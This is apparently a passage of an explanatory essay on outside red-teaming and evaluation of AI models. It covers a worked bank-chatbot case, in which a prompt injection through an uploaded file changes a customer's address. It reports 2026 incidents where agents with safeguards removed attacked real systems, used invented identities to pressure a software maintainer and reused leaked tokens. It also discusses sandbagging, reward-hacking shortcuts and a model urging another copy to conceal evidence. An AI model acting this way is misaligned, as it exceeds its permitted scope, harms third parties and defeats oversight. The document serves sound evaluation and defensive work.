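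Companies do sometimes state the test settings clearly. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that this figure describes the model without cyber safeguards, not in normal use. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5* shows that safeguards can greatly change the results. Mythos 5 scores far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, but Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cyber requests and pass them to that older model.

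UK AISI's report on the Zero Energy network is a good example to follow. According to Help Net Security, the institute disclosed that the models' safeguards were off, that no security team was watching the network, and that one Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. It also admitted that a router, misconfigured by mistake, had let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. Without that disclosure, the result would have seemed slightly more impressive than it was.

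Kaur would ask for much more, including the exact number of trials and failures. Kaur found only one harm rate with both numbers in nine public documents from leading developers. That level of detail suits benchmarks better than a campaign by four people with an unusual idea. But any test report does seem to need the version of the system that the testers attacked. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A test that found no flaws in GPT-6 Astra in September would have been a poor guide to its successor two months later.

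## Who does what in a joint test, and who contains the model?

A test report can state the hours, the flags and the switched-off settings only if somebody recorded them during the test. The tester and the owner have to agree beforehand who will record them, who chooses the attacks, who decides how serious a flaw is, and who keeps a model without its usual safeguards away from real systems. In July 2026, containment failed at two testing organisations at almost the same time.

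### What evaluators and developers expect of each other

Evaluators and developers have both published rules for outside tests, and each side's rules mostly guard against mistakes by the other.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, comes from evaluators. It seems to be the standard that a new network of independent evaluators promised in its launch announcement, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also contributed, according to the nonprofit's *November 2025 progress report*.

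*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators should at least be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally they should see its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. The owner grants access, but the evaluators should control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

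The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. But its member companies use them "where appropriate", which seems to leave the choice to the developer.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is mainly about the evaluator's duties. OpenAI wants evaluators to say whether a test measures what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. It wants reports to describe the budget and the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. It also wants evaluators to check for problems that distort results, such as broken tasks, refusals, and models that exploit a shortcut in the scoring.

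In return, OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and shows them the models' reasoning where they need it. METR and Apollo Research have had that access since GPT-5. OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent, because a stripped-down harness can make a model look weaker than it is. This gives OpenAI some say over the method, which AEF-1 leaves to the evaluator, but it probably does little harm as long as evaluators can add their own harnesses.

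Neither side wrote much about containment. Adan and colleagues list no AEF-1 condition that concerns it. OpenAI's playbook comes closest, in a footnote saying that harnesses for longer tasks may change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to monitor.

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, funding and model access the test needs. In a 2025 joint exercise by several countries' AI institutes, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Whoever runs the model also determines, deliberately or not, what it can reach.

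### A bank's chatbot, from scope to report

Neither AEF-1's conditions nor the playbook covers a whole engagement step by step. The table follows the principle throughout that the testers control the search for flaws and the owner controls its own secrets and repairs.

| Step | Who decides | Who acts | What goes wrong if the other side takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and scope | The owner, after the testers have challenged its draft | Both | Testers may attack systems the owner has no right to offer |
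| Access agreement | Both | The owner opens accounts and changes settings | An owner alone may keep control of the testers' notes; testers alone may take more access than they need |
| Blind phase | The testers | The testers attack; the owner keeps logs | The owner's hints spoil the record of what an outsider can do |
| Release of inside information | The owner, in response to the testers' requests | The owner | Testers collect secrets they have no use for |
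| Informed phase | The testers | The testers, with the owner's engineers available | The owner's staff steer the search towards flaws they already suspect |
| Triage | The owner sets priorities; the testers rate the difficulty of each attack | Both check the evidence | Testers may misjudge the damage to the business |
| Repair | The owner | The owner | Testers end up checking their own repairs |
| Retest | The testers | The testers | The owner may check only the attack in the report |
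| Report | The testers | The testers write; the owner checks facts and secrets | The owner can soften the findings |

Sometimes the owner controls only part of the system being tested. For example, the bank built its customer-service assistant on a rented model and has hired an outside firm to attack it. The assistant can now read files that customers upload, as well as change addresses.

The bank worries most about fraudsters who hold an ordinary account, so it makes them the threat model. OpenAI advises testing against the strongest attack that the chosen adversary could credibly mount on a stated budget. The bank learns little about determined fraudsters if the testers try only simple prompts, but a flaw may look more likely or more severe than it is if their budget far exceeds any fraudster's.

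The bank can authorise attacks on its own software but not on the developer's classifiers. If it doesn't ask the developer for permission, the developer may notice the attacks and suspend the bank's account during the test. The bank's first draft left out uploaded files because another department runs that service, but the bank adds them after the testers object.

The access agreement comes next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such agreements cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. The paper is about assessors who work inside AI companies, but the list also suits the bank. It also notes that it is hard to predict every kind of access an evaluator will need, and that granting more in a hurry can expose sensitive systems. The bank and the testers therefore agree on how to request extra access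 and how quickly the bank must answer. The developer signs a separate letter that exempts the test accounts from bans.

In the blind phase, the testers get two dummy customer accounts and no help, so that their findings don't depend on what the bank already knows. They log in to one account and spend three days trying to change the address on the other. Every attempt fails, and they record each one.

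The bank then hands over the system prompt, the list of tools and a diagram of how text reaches the model. The developer tells the testers that its classifier checks all text labelled as coming from a customer. Comparing the two, the testers notice that the bank's software labels text from uploaded files as the bank's own material, so the classifier doesn't check it. Neither company would have found this gap in its own documents. The bank had assumed that the developer checked everything, and the developer had assumed that the bank labelled its text correctly.

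The testers uploaded a file containing instructions for the assistant, and the assistant changed the second dummy customer's address. The testers chose this attack themselves, while the bank's engineers answered questions and reset the accounts.

During triage, the bank checks its logs to confirm that the assistant actually changed the address and didn't just claim to. This kind of checking can change a result a lot. OpenAI's playbook cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the first scores suggested that the model could often complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

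The testers rate the bank's flaw as hard to find but easy to exploit. The bank knows it mails replacement cards to the address on file, so it gives the fix top priority. If the two sides had disagreed, the report could have included both ratings.

The bank corrects the labels within a day and then changes its account software to reject address changes for anyone except the customer who is logged in. The developer can warn other companies that may have made the same mistake, which the bank can't do. The testers then try the original file several times, along with variations on it, against the assistant that customers use. The bank also needs a rule for later retests, because the developer may update the model at any time. Finally, the testers write the report, and both companies check it for errors and secrets.

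### When the safeguards are off

The bank's test used dummy accounts, so the damage was limited to a fictional customer's address, which the engineers changed back. Tests of what a model could do in a cyberattack are more dangerous, because the developer often removes some safeguards and the tester gives the model tools.

If a tester reads a helpful-only model's answers in a chat window, nothing happens until a person acts on them. An AI agent can use tools to act by itself, so testers run it in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to separate the test from everything else.

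On July 25, 2026, AISI began comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which it was allowed to do as a trusted partner, to measure the models' underlying abilities. It had also given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

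In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

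Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the models because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

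The activity started on July 25, but AISI's security team didn't notice it until July 28, when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It had caught the activity with its general security monitoring because it had no monitoring designed for the evaluation. It told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the alert.

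The agents used the internet connection AISI had given them, and none broke out of its sandbox. AISI had already worked on the parts of this problem separately. In March it published a test of whether agents can escape from sandboxes, and on July 21 it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A strong sandbox doesn't help much against a model that looks for shortcuts if the tester has given it a way out. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

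The agents' instructions were also incomplete. They listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several that were off limits, but didn't cover what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents overstepped even in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

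AISI's account makes it hard to believe that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Much of the account concerns AISI's own mistakes, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.

### The wrong sandbox settings at Irregular

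Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI and other developers, meant its sandbox to be offline and told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In one test, the target's invented name matched a real website's address by coincidence. An OpenAI model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, then found and used credentials for operating it. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29, paused the evaluations and began an audit. By August 4, the audit had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

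OpenAI adds that the same testing environment had caused related incidents with other companies' models. On July 30, Anthropic reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems from a third party's misconfigured environment. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (Captain Compliance, 2026) doesn't name the third party, but the date and the fault both fit Irregular.

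| Party | What it controlled | What it seems to have assumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | The models, and permission to remove safeguards | The tester's environment would contain the models |
| AISI | The simulated networks, the internet connection, the instructions and the monitoring | Agents would use the internet only to get tools for the task |
| Irregular | The sandbox, the instructions and the fictional target | The sandbox was offline |

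The developers had agreed to remove one layer of protection and were relying on the testers for another. Anthropic later said it had depended too much on the environment as a single layer of containment.

A routine check of the settings would have caught Irregular's mistake but not the problem at AISI, where the internet was on by choice. To prevent the AISI incident, someone would have had to question that choice, or at least watch what the agents did with the connection. So a checklist of technical settings can't replace a discussion of the risks before each test.

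### How the developers and AISI responded

Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused some of its own. By August 31 it had allowed outside evaluations to resume, with new requirements for partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Captain Compliance describes four main ones:

- The sandbox should normally have no connection except to the model's API (the interface through which outside software uses it), and the API credentials should stay outside the sandbox. Partners should check this before every evaluation.
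- Partners should test the sandbox before they test the model. This includes having the model try to escape under close supervision and without internet access.
- Every prompt should state the permitted and prohibited targets and actions, and the limits of the network.
- A monitoring system should compare the model's behaviour with those limits, alert a person if the model crosses them, and end the run.

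Anthropic also recommends that testers tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The original wording is a factual claim, and at Irregular it was false. A model told this that reaches a real website has some reason to treat the site as part of the simulation. The new wording still applies if the model discovers a connection.

Wording won't solve everything. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that its models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. Anthropic also describes the models as reckless because they were willing to take potentially harmful actions to succeed at an exercise. Anthropic can do more about these model problems than a testing firm can.

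Developers make containment mistakes too. Anthropic searched the records of its earlier internal evaluations and found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though it found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox and reached an unauthorised outside resource. So moving every risky test to the developer's own machines wouldn't necessarily make the tests safe.

On August 4, OpenAI promised that in the following weeks it would review its approach to outside testing. The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It would also consider what OpenAI should expect from partners on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting an incident. OpenAI's playbook from ten weeks earlier had left out most of these subjects. The company also planned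 to bring together AI institutes, evaluators and other developers to discuss shared practices, and Irregular began writing a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely.

AISI said it would build finer network controls into its cyber ranges and add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation and check that every task has a solution within the rules. AISI also planned an independent review by METR. On October 1, two months after the incident, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On October 12 it published its views on technical best practice for AI developers, and on October 23 an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on public software.

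### Do tighter rules reduce useful access?

The new rules should make little difference to many tests of safeguards. A tester who sends disguised questions about biology to a chatbot, reads the classifier scores and grades the answers doesn't need to give the model any tools. The strictest rules can apply to tests that combine weak safeguards, a capable agent and a connection to real systems, where the danger is greatest.

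Cyber tests lose some realism without the internet, because real attackers download tools and look things up. Testers can restore some of that realism by copying tools into the sandbox beforehand or by allowing connections to a few approved sites. AISI says it already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it may not lose much from the change. Simulations can also reveal dangerous behaviour. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

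However, a simulation works only if the model treats it as real, and removing internet access could make a test easier for the model to recognise. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name despite countermeasures.

Clear instructions have a similar drawback. They don't matter much when testers want to know whether a model can break into a network. But if testers want to know whether the model will overstep without being told not to, a list of prohibited actions changes what the test measures. They could then leave out the list, provided the sandbox would contain the model even if it attempted every prohibited action.

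Following the rules also takes time. If checking the sandbox and setting up the monitoring takes one day, a team with five working days loses a fifth of its testing time, while a team with 20 days loses a twentieth. A large government institute can probably reuse its sandbox and monitoring from one test to the next, but a small university group may have to build them from scratch. Developers who want stricter containment without losing smaller testers could lend those testers a pre-checked sandbox or give them more time.

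A developer could go further and run the sandbox itself. That would be convenient for testers, but it would give the company control over the infrastructure used to assess its own model. In the evaluations they studied, Adan and colleagues judged evaluators who designed a test without controlling its infrastructure to be partially independent at most. They based those judgments on public documents, but the concern about independence is reasonable. The developer could end the test, limit what the testers tried, or watch every attack and start fixing flaws before the blind phase was over.

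It seems better for the testers to run the sandbox and the monitoring, and for the developer to see proof that both work before it switches anything off. Both sides should be able to stop the test immediately. The developer can do this without reading the testers' prompts, by cutting off access to the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that logging, automatic detection of unusual behaviour and agreed responses could make developers more comfortable with broad access. If so, some of the new rules could increase access.

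The agreement should also say how soon each side must report an incident and how testing can resume afterwards. Anthropic's halt showed that a developer can stop outside cyber testing however good any one tester's sandbox is. Adan and colleagues describe the concern that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could lose them future access. The same pressure could lead a tester to hide its own containment failure, especially if no one outside has noticed it. A tester would have less reason to do so if the agreement guaranteed renewed access after prompt reporting and a verified repair.

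## How are secrets protected, and how can testers check what they are told?

A system owner who shares inside information has to trust the testers to keep it secret, and the testers have to decide how far to believe what they are told. In the bank test, the developer told the testers that its classifier checked all text labelled as coming from a customer. A fraudster who learned this before the bank corrected its labels could have exploited it just as the testers did. The testers also took a risk, because they hadn't seen the classifier and were relying on the developer's description of it.

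### What an owner could lose

A list of working attacks is probably the most useful thing a criminal could steal from a test, but it loses much of its value once the owner fixes the flaws. A stolen safeguard design stays useful longer, because few owners can rebuild their safeguards every few months. Someone who gets into a helpful-only model can misuse it without copying anything. Testers may also unintentionally carry knowledge to a rival developer.

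Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate eight kinds of access against eight kinds of risk. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops with evaluators, AI developers and security specialists. Google supported the project. In their Access–Risk Matrix, "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" means that it helps only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix.

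| What testers receive | Model theft | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Settings, such as system prompts | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Permission to read the model's internals | High | Medium | High | Not applicable |
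| Permission to change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |

The matrix's high rating for queries is a little misleading. Jailbreaking a model requires sending it requests, but any customer can already do that with a released product, so giving a tester an ordinary account adds very little risk. An account on a helpful-only model adds much more, but the matrix has no separate row for it.

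Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation results and queries among the least risky things to share. That risk rating seems too low for red-team results, at least until the owner has fixed the flaws. Hurel and colleagues do call their ratings indicative, and they expect people to adjust them to suit the case.

The paper's examples of real leaks mostly come from elsewhere in the technology industry. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens of a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. None of the examples involves a red-teamer leaking a safeguard's weaknesses. Such leaks may be rare, or they may stay private, since according to the paper there is no comprehensive system for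 reporting AI incidents publicly.

### Limiting what testers can take away

The simplest precaution is least privilege, which means giving each account only the access its user needs. In the chatbot example, the tester's account could show the scores for the tester's own requests but not for customers' requests, and it could expire on the last day of the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend automatic expiry because a thief can use a forgotten account. But the tester needs the scores, so anyone who steals the login during the test will see them too.

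The owner can also log every request the testers send and every document they open. Logs discourage theft and help the owner work out what has leaked, but they don't stop anyone from photographing a screen. To protect the blind phase, the owner can show the logs to its security staff but not to the engineers who built the safeguards.

For the most sensitive documents, the owner may insist that testers read them in its offices, on its own computers. Testers then can't lose a copy, but they still remember what they read. Travelling to an office also takes time, and testers may want to reread a document halfway through an attack, once they understand which paragraph matters.

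A non-disclosure agreement in principle covers what testers remember. It gives the owner a right to sue, which is a good deterrent against selling secrets but can't undo a leak. It also works poorly for knowledge that testers take to a rival. A tester who has learned that classifiers of one design tend to miss a certain kind of disguise will probably try that disguise on the next classifier, and it's hard to say whether the tester is using a stolen secret or ordinary professional experience.

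To protect the model, owners usually keep the weights on their own machines and let testers send queries through an API. The owner could add API functions that report the model's internal activity or train it on the tester's examples, without releasing the weights. However, someone who collects enough of the model's answers can train an imitation of it, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distill OpenAI's models. An API also doesn't make a helpful-only model's answers less dangerous.

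A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the person running the machine can't normally read. An owner could load the weights into an enclave, let testers run white-box tests there, and release only the results. Some information can still escape, because the results may reveal something about the weights and attackers can sometimes infer secrets from side effects of the computation, such as how long it takes. Testers will also find it hard to improvise if the owner has to approve every program that enters the enclave.

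### How METR keeps developers' secrets

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control in their list. But transcripts and notes often end up on the tester's computers, where the tester has to protect them. METR has published an outline of how it protects such material.

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only one project team may see. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so staff don't have to remember it. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can send it requests or read its answers. METR gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. They also call the developer the "playful-panda lab".

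METR thinks leaks are likely to happen in ordinary conversation, so new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Its policy warns staff about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about using inside knowledge to bet on public prediction markets. It also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model. If they said no about four developers and declined to comment on a fifth, a listener could easily guess that METR had access to the fifth developer's model.

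METR's staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and software monitors the logs for signs of a stolen account. If an alert stays unresolved for 12 hours, the system escalates it. METR also records and reviews slips and near misses, though it doesn't publish how many there have been.

These measures are less effective when the same researcher works on one developer's model one month and a rival's the next, because the researcher still remembers the first project. METR's outline mentions no waiting period between such projects. Separating projects also means that fewer colleagues can check the work. When METR reviewed a report by Anthropic in 2025, only a small team could see the material at first, and METR later arranged for the rest of its core staff to see it.

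### Is the tested version the released one?

Testers have their own reasons to be careful, beginning with which version of the system they are given. OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Early access gives the developer time to act on the results, but the model may change before customers get it. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version and another that OpenAI called "railfree", presumably because it lacked some of the usual safeguards. A report that names both versions makes it much clearer what the results apply to.

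A version name doesn't reliably identify a system, because the owner may change a classifier's threshold without changing the name. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file, is more reliable because it changes if any part of the file changes. But testers who use a model through an API don't have the files, so they have to accept the fingerprint the owner gives them. An enclave can help, because some enclaves produce a proof of which files they have loaded.

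Testers can also send the same requests before and after release and compare the results. Requests that score close to the blocking threshold are especially useful. Suppose the chatbot's owner raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 after the test. The classifier will now let through a request that scores 0.53, but it will still block one that scores 0.98, so a tester who resends only obvious attacks won't notice the change. The tester should resend several requests from just above and just below the old threshold, because the model may itself refuse some that the classifier lets through, which would hide the change.

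### Comparing what owners say with what they do

A similar approach works for documents. If, according to the design document, a classifier checks every uploaded file, the tester can upload a file that the classifier should block and see what happens. A mismatch means that either the document or the product is wrong, and the owner will want to know. Testers can check claims this way only if they can trigger the behavior described. No request to the chatbot will reveal how the owner trained it, or whether the owner's staff found a flaw and left it off the list.

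It is harder for a system owner to tailor material that existed before the test than answers written for the testers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report, Anthropic shared unredacted samples from its earlier alignment tests, among other internal documents. Raw records like these let a reviewer see what a summary left out. They are more useful if the reviewer picks the samples, because an owner who chooses 50 conversations out of 10,000 can make almost any safeguard look good.

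Even complete logs contain only what the owner's monitoring recorded. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if a future model shows far fewer problems, since the model may have learned to avoid detection. Outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether such a model behaved better or hid its misbehaviour, and an ordinary test before release doesn't give them that access.

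A tester can check whether monitoring works by slipping known examples of bad behaviour into the records and counting how many the monitor finds. METR considered doing this with Anthropic's monitors in 2025, using examples it already had. It dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the examples didn't closely match what the monitors were meant to detect. It still recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on known incidents or on models with planted faults.

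Even accurate documents can draw testers towards what the owner already worries about. To guard against this, testers can write down their own ideas before reading the documents, and one team member can avoid reading the documents. Testers can also ask the owner what it hasn't tested.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR asks the developer directly about facts that no test can reveal. It introduced an "assurance checklist" in its evaluation of GPT-5 before the model's 2025 release. METR worried that its measurements might understate the model's capabilities and that the model's written reasoning might misrepresent its intentions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made it more confident that neither the measurements nor the reasoning was misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, so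 it wasn't relying on the answers alone.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes a similar checklist in full. It has ten assumptions, and the developer states whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains why. They fall roughly into four groups:

- **Hidden ability.** The developer did not train the model to conceal a relevant skill, and the model has no unusual tools or features that METR doesn't know about.
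- **Readable reasoning.** METR sees the model's original reasoning, not a summary, and the developer did not train the model to make that reasoning look innocent.
- **Sandbagging.** Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training.
- **Completeness.** METR's access is good enough to get results close to the best the developer has seen, and the developer has withheld nothing essential.

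Many of the assumptions concern only what the developer *knows*. A company can honestly say that it has never seen its model sandbag if it has never looked. For sandbagging, the checklist therefore also requires the developer to have run monitoring that "should be expected to detect this behavior if it was present". Testers of safeguards could add a similar requirement, because "We know of no way past the classifier" is much stronger evidence when the developer also describes who tried and for how long.

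METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers. Giving a false answer is riskier when hundreds of employees might recognize it as false. METR then asked to interview employees who had *not* seen the answers, to check whether they would give the same account. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview is very little evidence, but the method seems good.

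Follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was apparently an honest mistake, and METR might never have learned of the error if it had filed the checklist without asking more. In another case, METR asked how much more computing power had gone into the newer model. Anthropic explained its estimate, but METR couldn't directly verify the figures.

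A company determined to deceive its testers could probably pass all of these checks. It could give false answers, keep the testers away from the few employees who knew the truth, and prepare a plausible explanation for each follow-up question. The checks are better at catching mistakes, which are presumably more common than deception.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it published a table listing its key assumptions and summarizing OpenAI's response to each. One assumption was that METR's results were consistent with OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI responded that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR tested part of this by running the model in OpenAI's coding harness, where the model seemed to do worse than in METR's, but this check couldn't reveal a technique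 that OpenAI had withheld. Under the table, METR wrote, "We have not independently verified these statements, and assume they are true".

Readers of the Anthropic review have less to go on, because METR could publish the questions but not the answers.

### When the evidence stays private

A reviewer who has seen confidential evidence can at least show which conclusions depend on it. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages left out of the public version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marks where those passages or private messages affected METR's opinion. Some objections are labeled "resolved by private correspondence", so readers know that METR dropped them because of information that isn't public. METR also states that it reviewed the February 11 version, and lists what changed in its review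 after Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3.

METR adjusted its confidence when a claim had only partial support. Anthropic had used an AI to scan training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those tasks. METR accepted that this reduced the uncertainty and downgraded its objection from significant to minor, but did not drop it.

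A staff survey was harder to check. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first given a more positive answer and changed their minds only after Anthropic followed up. METR couldn't tell how much pressure they had felt. The zero was accurate, but it would have misled anyone who didn't know how Anthropic had arrived at it.

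Anthropic admitted privately to METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks had some faults, and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Testers can apply the same reasoning to any owner. If three of ten claims they can check are wrong, they should be more sceptical of the claims they can't check.

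Sometimes nearly all the evidence is private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the Anthropic report it reviews relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and included only summaries of the results.

### How to word a claim that testers can't verify

Suppose the testers find a universal jailbreak in the chatbot. The owner replies that it has searched its records from March to May and found no customer using the jailbreak. That affects how urgent the repair is, but the testers can't check the claim directly because, for good privacy reasons, they can't read customers' conversations.

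The testers can still test the search by planting 20 attacks from accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts and asking the owner to search again. One manager knows which accounts they are, but the people running the search don't. The search finds 12 of the 20, or 60%. If two real customers had used the jailbreak, a search this good would have missed both 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If five had used it, the search would have missed all five about 1% of the time. So widespread use is unlikely, but one or two cases are quite possible.

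Even that is a little optimistic, because with only 20 planted attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. At 36%, the search would miss all five customers about 11% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the search catches or misses each customer independently, but five people who copied the same wording from a website would probably all be caught or all be missed.

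The report therefore shouldn't conclude that no customer has used the jailbreak. A better version would be:

> The owner states that it searched its records from March to May and found no customer using this jailbreak. The testers did not see the records and could not verify this. The testers planted 20 attacks, and the owner found 12 of them when it repeated the search. The testers give the repair high priority but do not recommend taking the chatbot offline. That recommendation assumes the owner's statement is true, and the testers would change it if the owner found a single case of real use.

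A reader who distrusts the owner can see which recommendation to doubt. If the owner had refused to repeat the search, the testers would have had to leave out the third sentence and set the priority as if someone might already be using the jailbreak.

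## Who gets access, and who decides what is published?

Even a carefully worded unverified claim will reach readers only if the system's owner gives the testers access and allows the report to be published. Owners usually choose the testers, decide what the testers may see, and keep some control over what the testers publish. In late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators argued publicly about all three.

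### How owners choose their testers

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on September 1, 2026, for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, Anthropic declined to give UK AISI the model for pre-launch testing, although similar US organisations got it. Anthropic had never before left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI also couldn't open an account and test the model after the launch, as anyone can with an ordinary chatbot.

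Nobody has confirmed why Anthropic gave the model to US testers but not to AISI, and the company hadn't answered ITPro's questions when the article appeared. In June the US had temporarily barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's models, so the company may have been wary of sending a new one abroad. It may also have worried about AISI's containment failure in July. Either concern would explain the difference in access. Anthropic's halt to outside cyber evaluations, which ended around the time of the launch, explains less because it should have affected US testers too.

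UK officials reportedly saw the decision as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies. In public, a Cabinet Office spokesperson was more diplomatic, saying that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic, that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, and that these risks don't stop at national borders. That is true, although American test results could still protect people in Britain if someone shared them.

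AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, so it had no legal way to insist. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but signing the code is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how deep the access must be. The three access levels described earlier are one proposal for specifying this. The EU's AI Act is stronger, but it mainly helps the regulator. The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. The Act gives no right of access to evaluators the Commission hasn't appointed.

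President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but a Reuters report in The Indian Express notes that the one-page accord doesn't explain how companies should arrange it. No current law seems to give outside testers a general right to information such as classifier scores or design documents, so they have to persuade the owner, who can refuse without giving a reason.

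### What "employee-like" access turned out to mean

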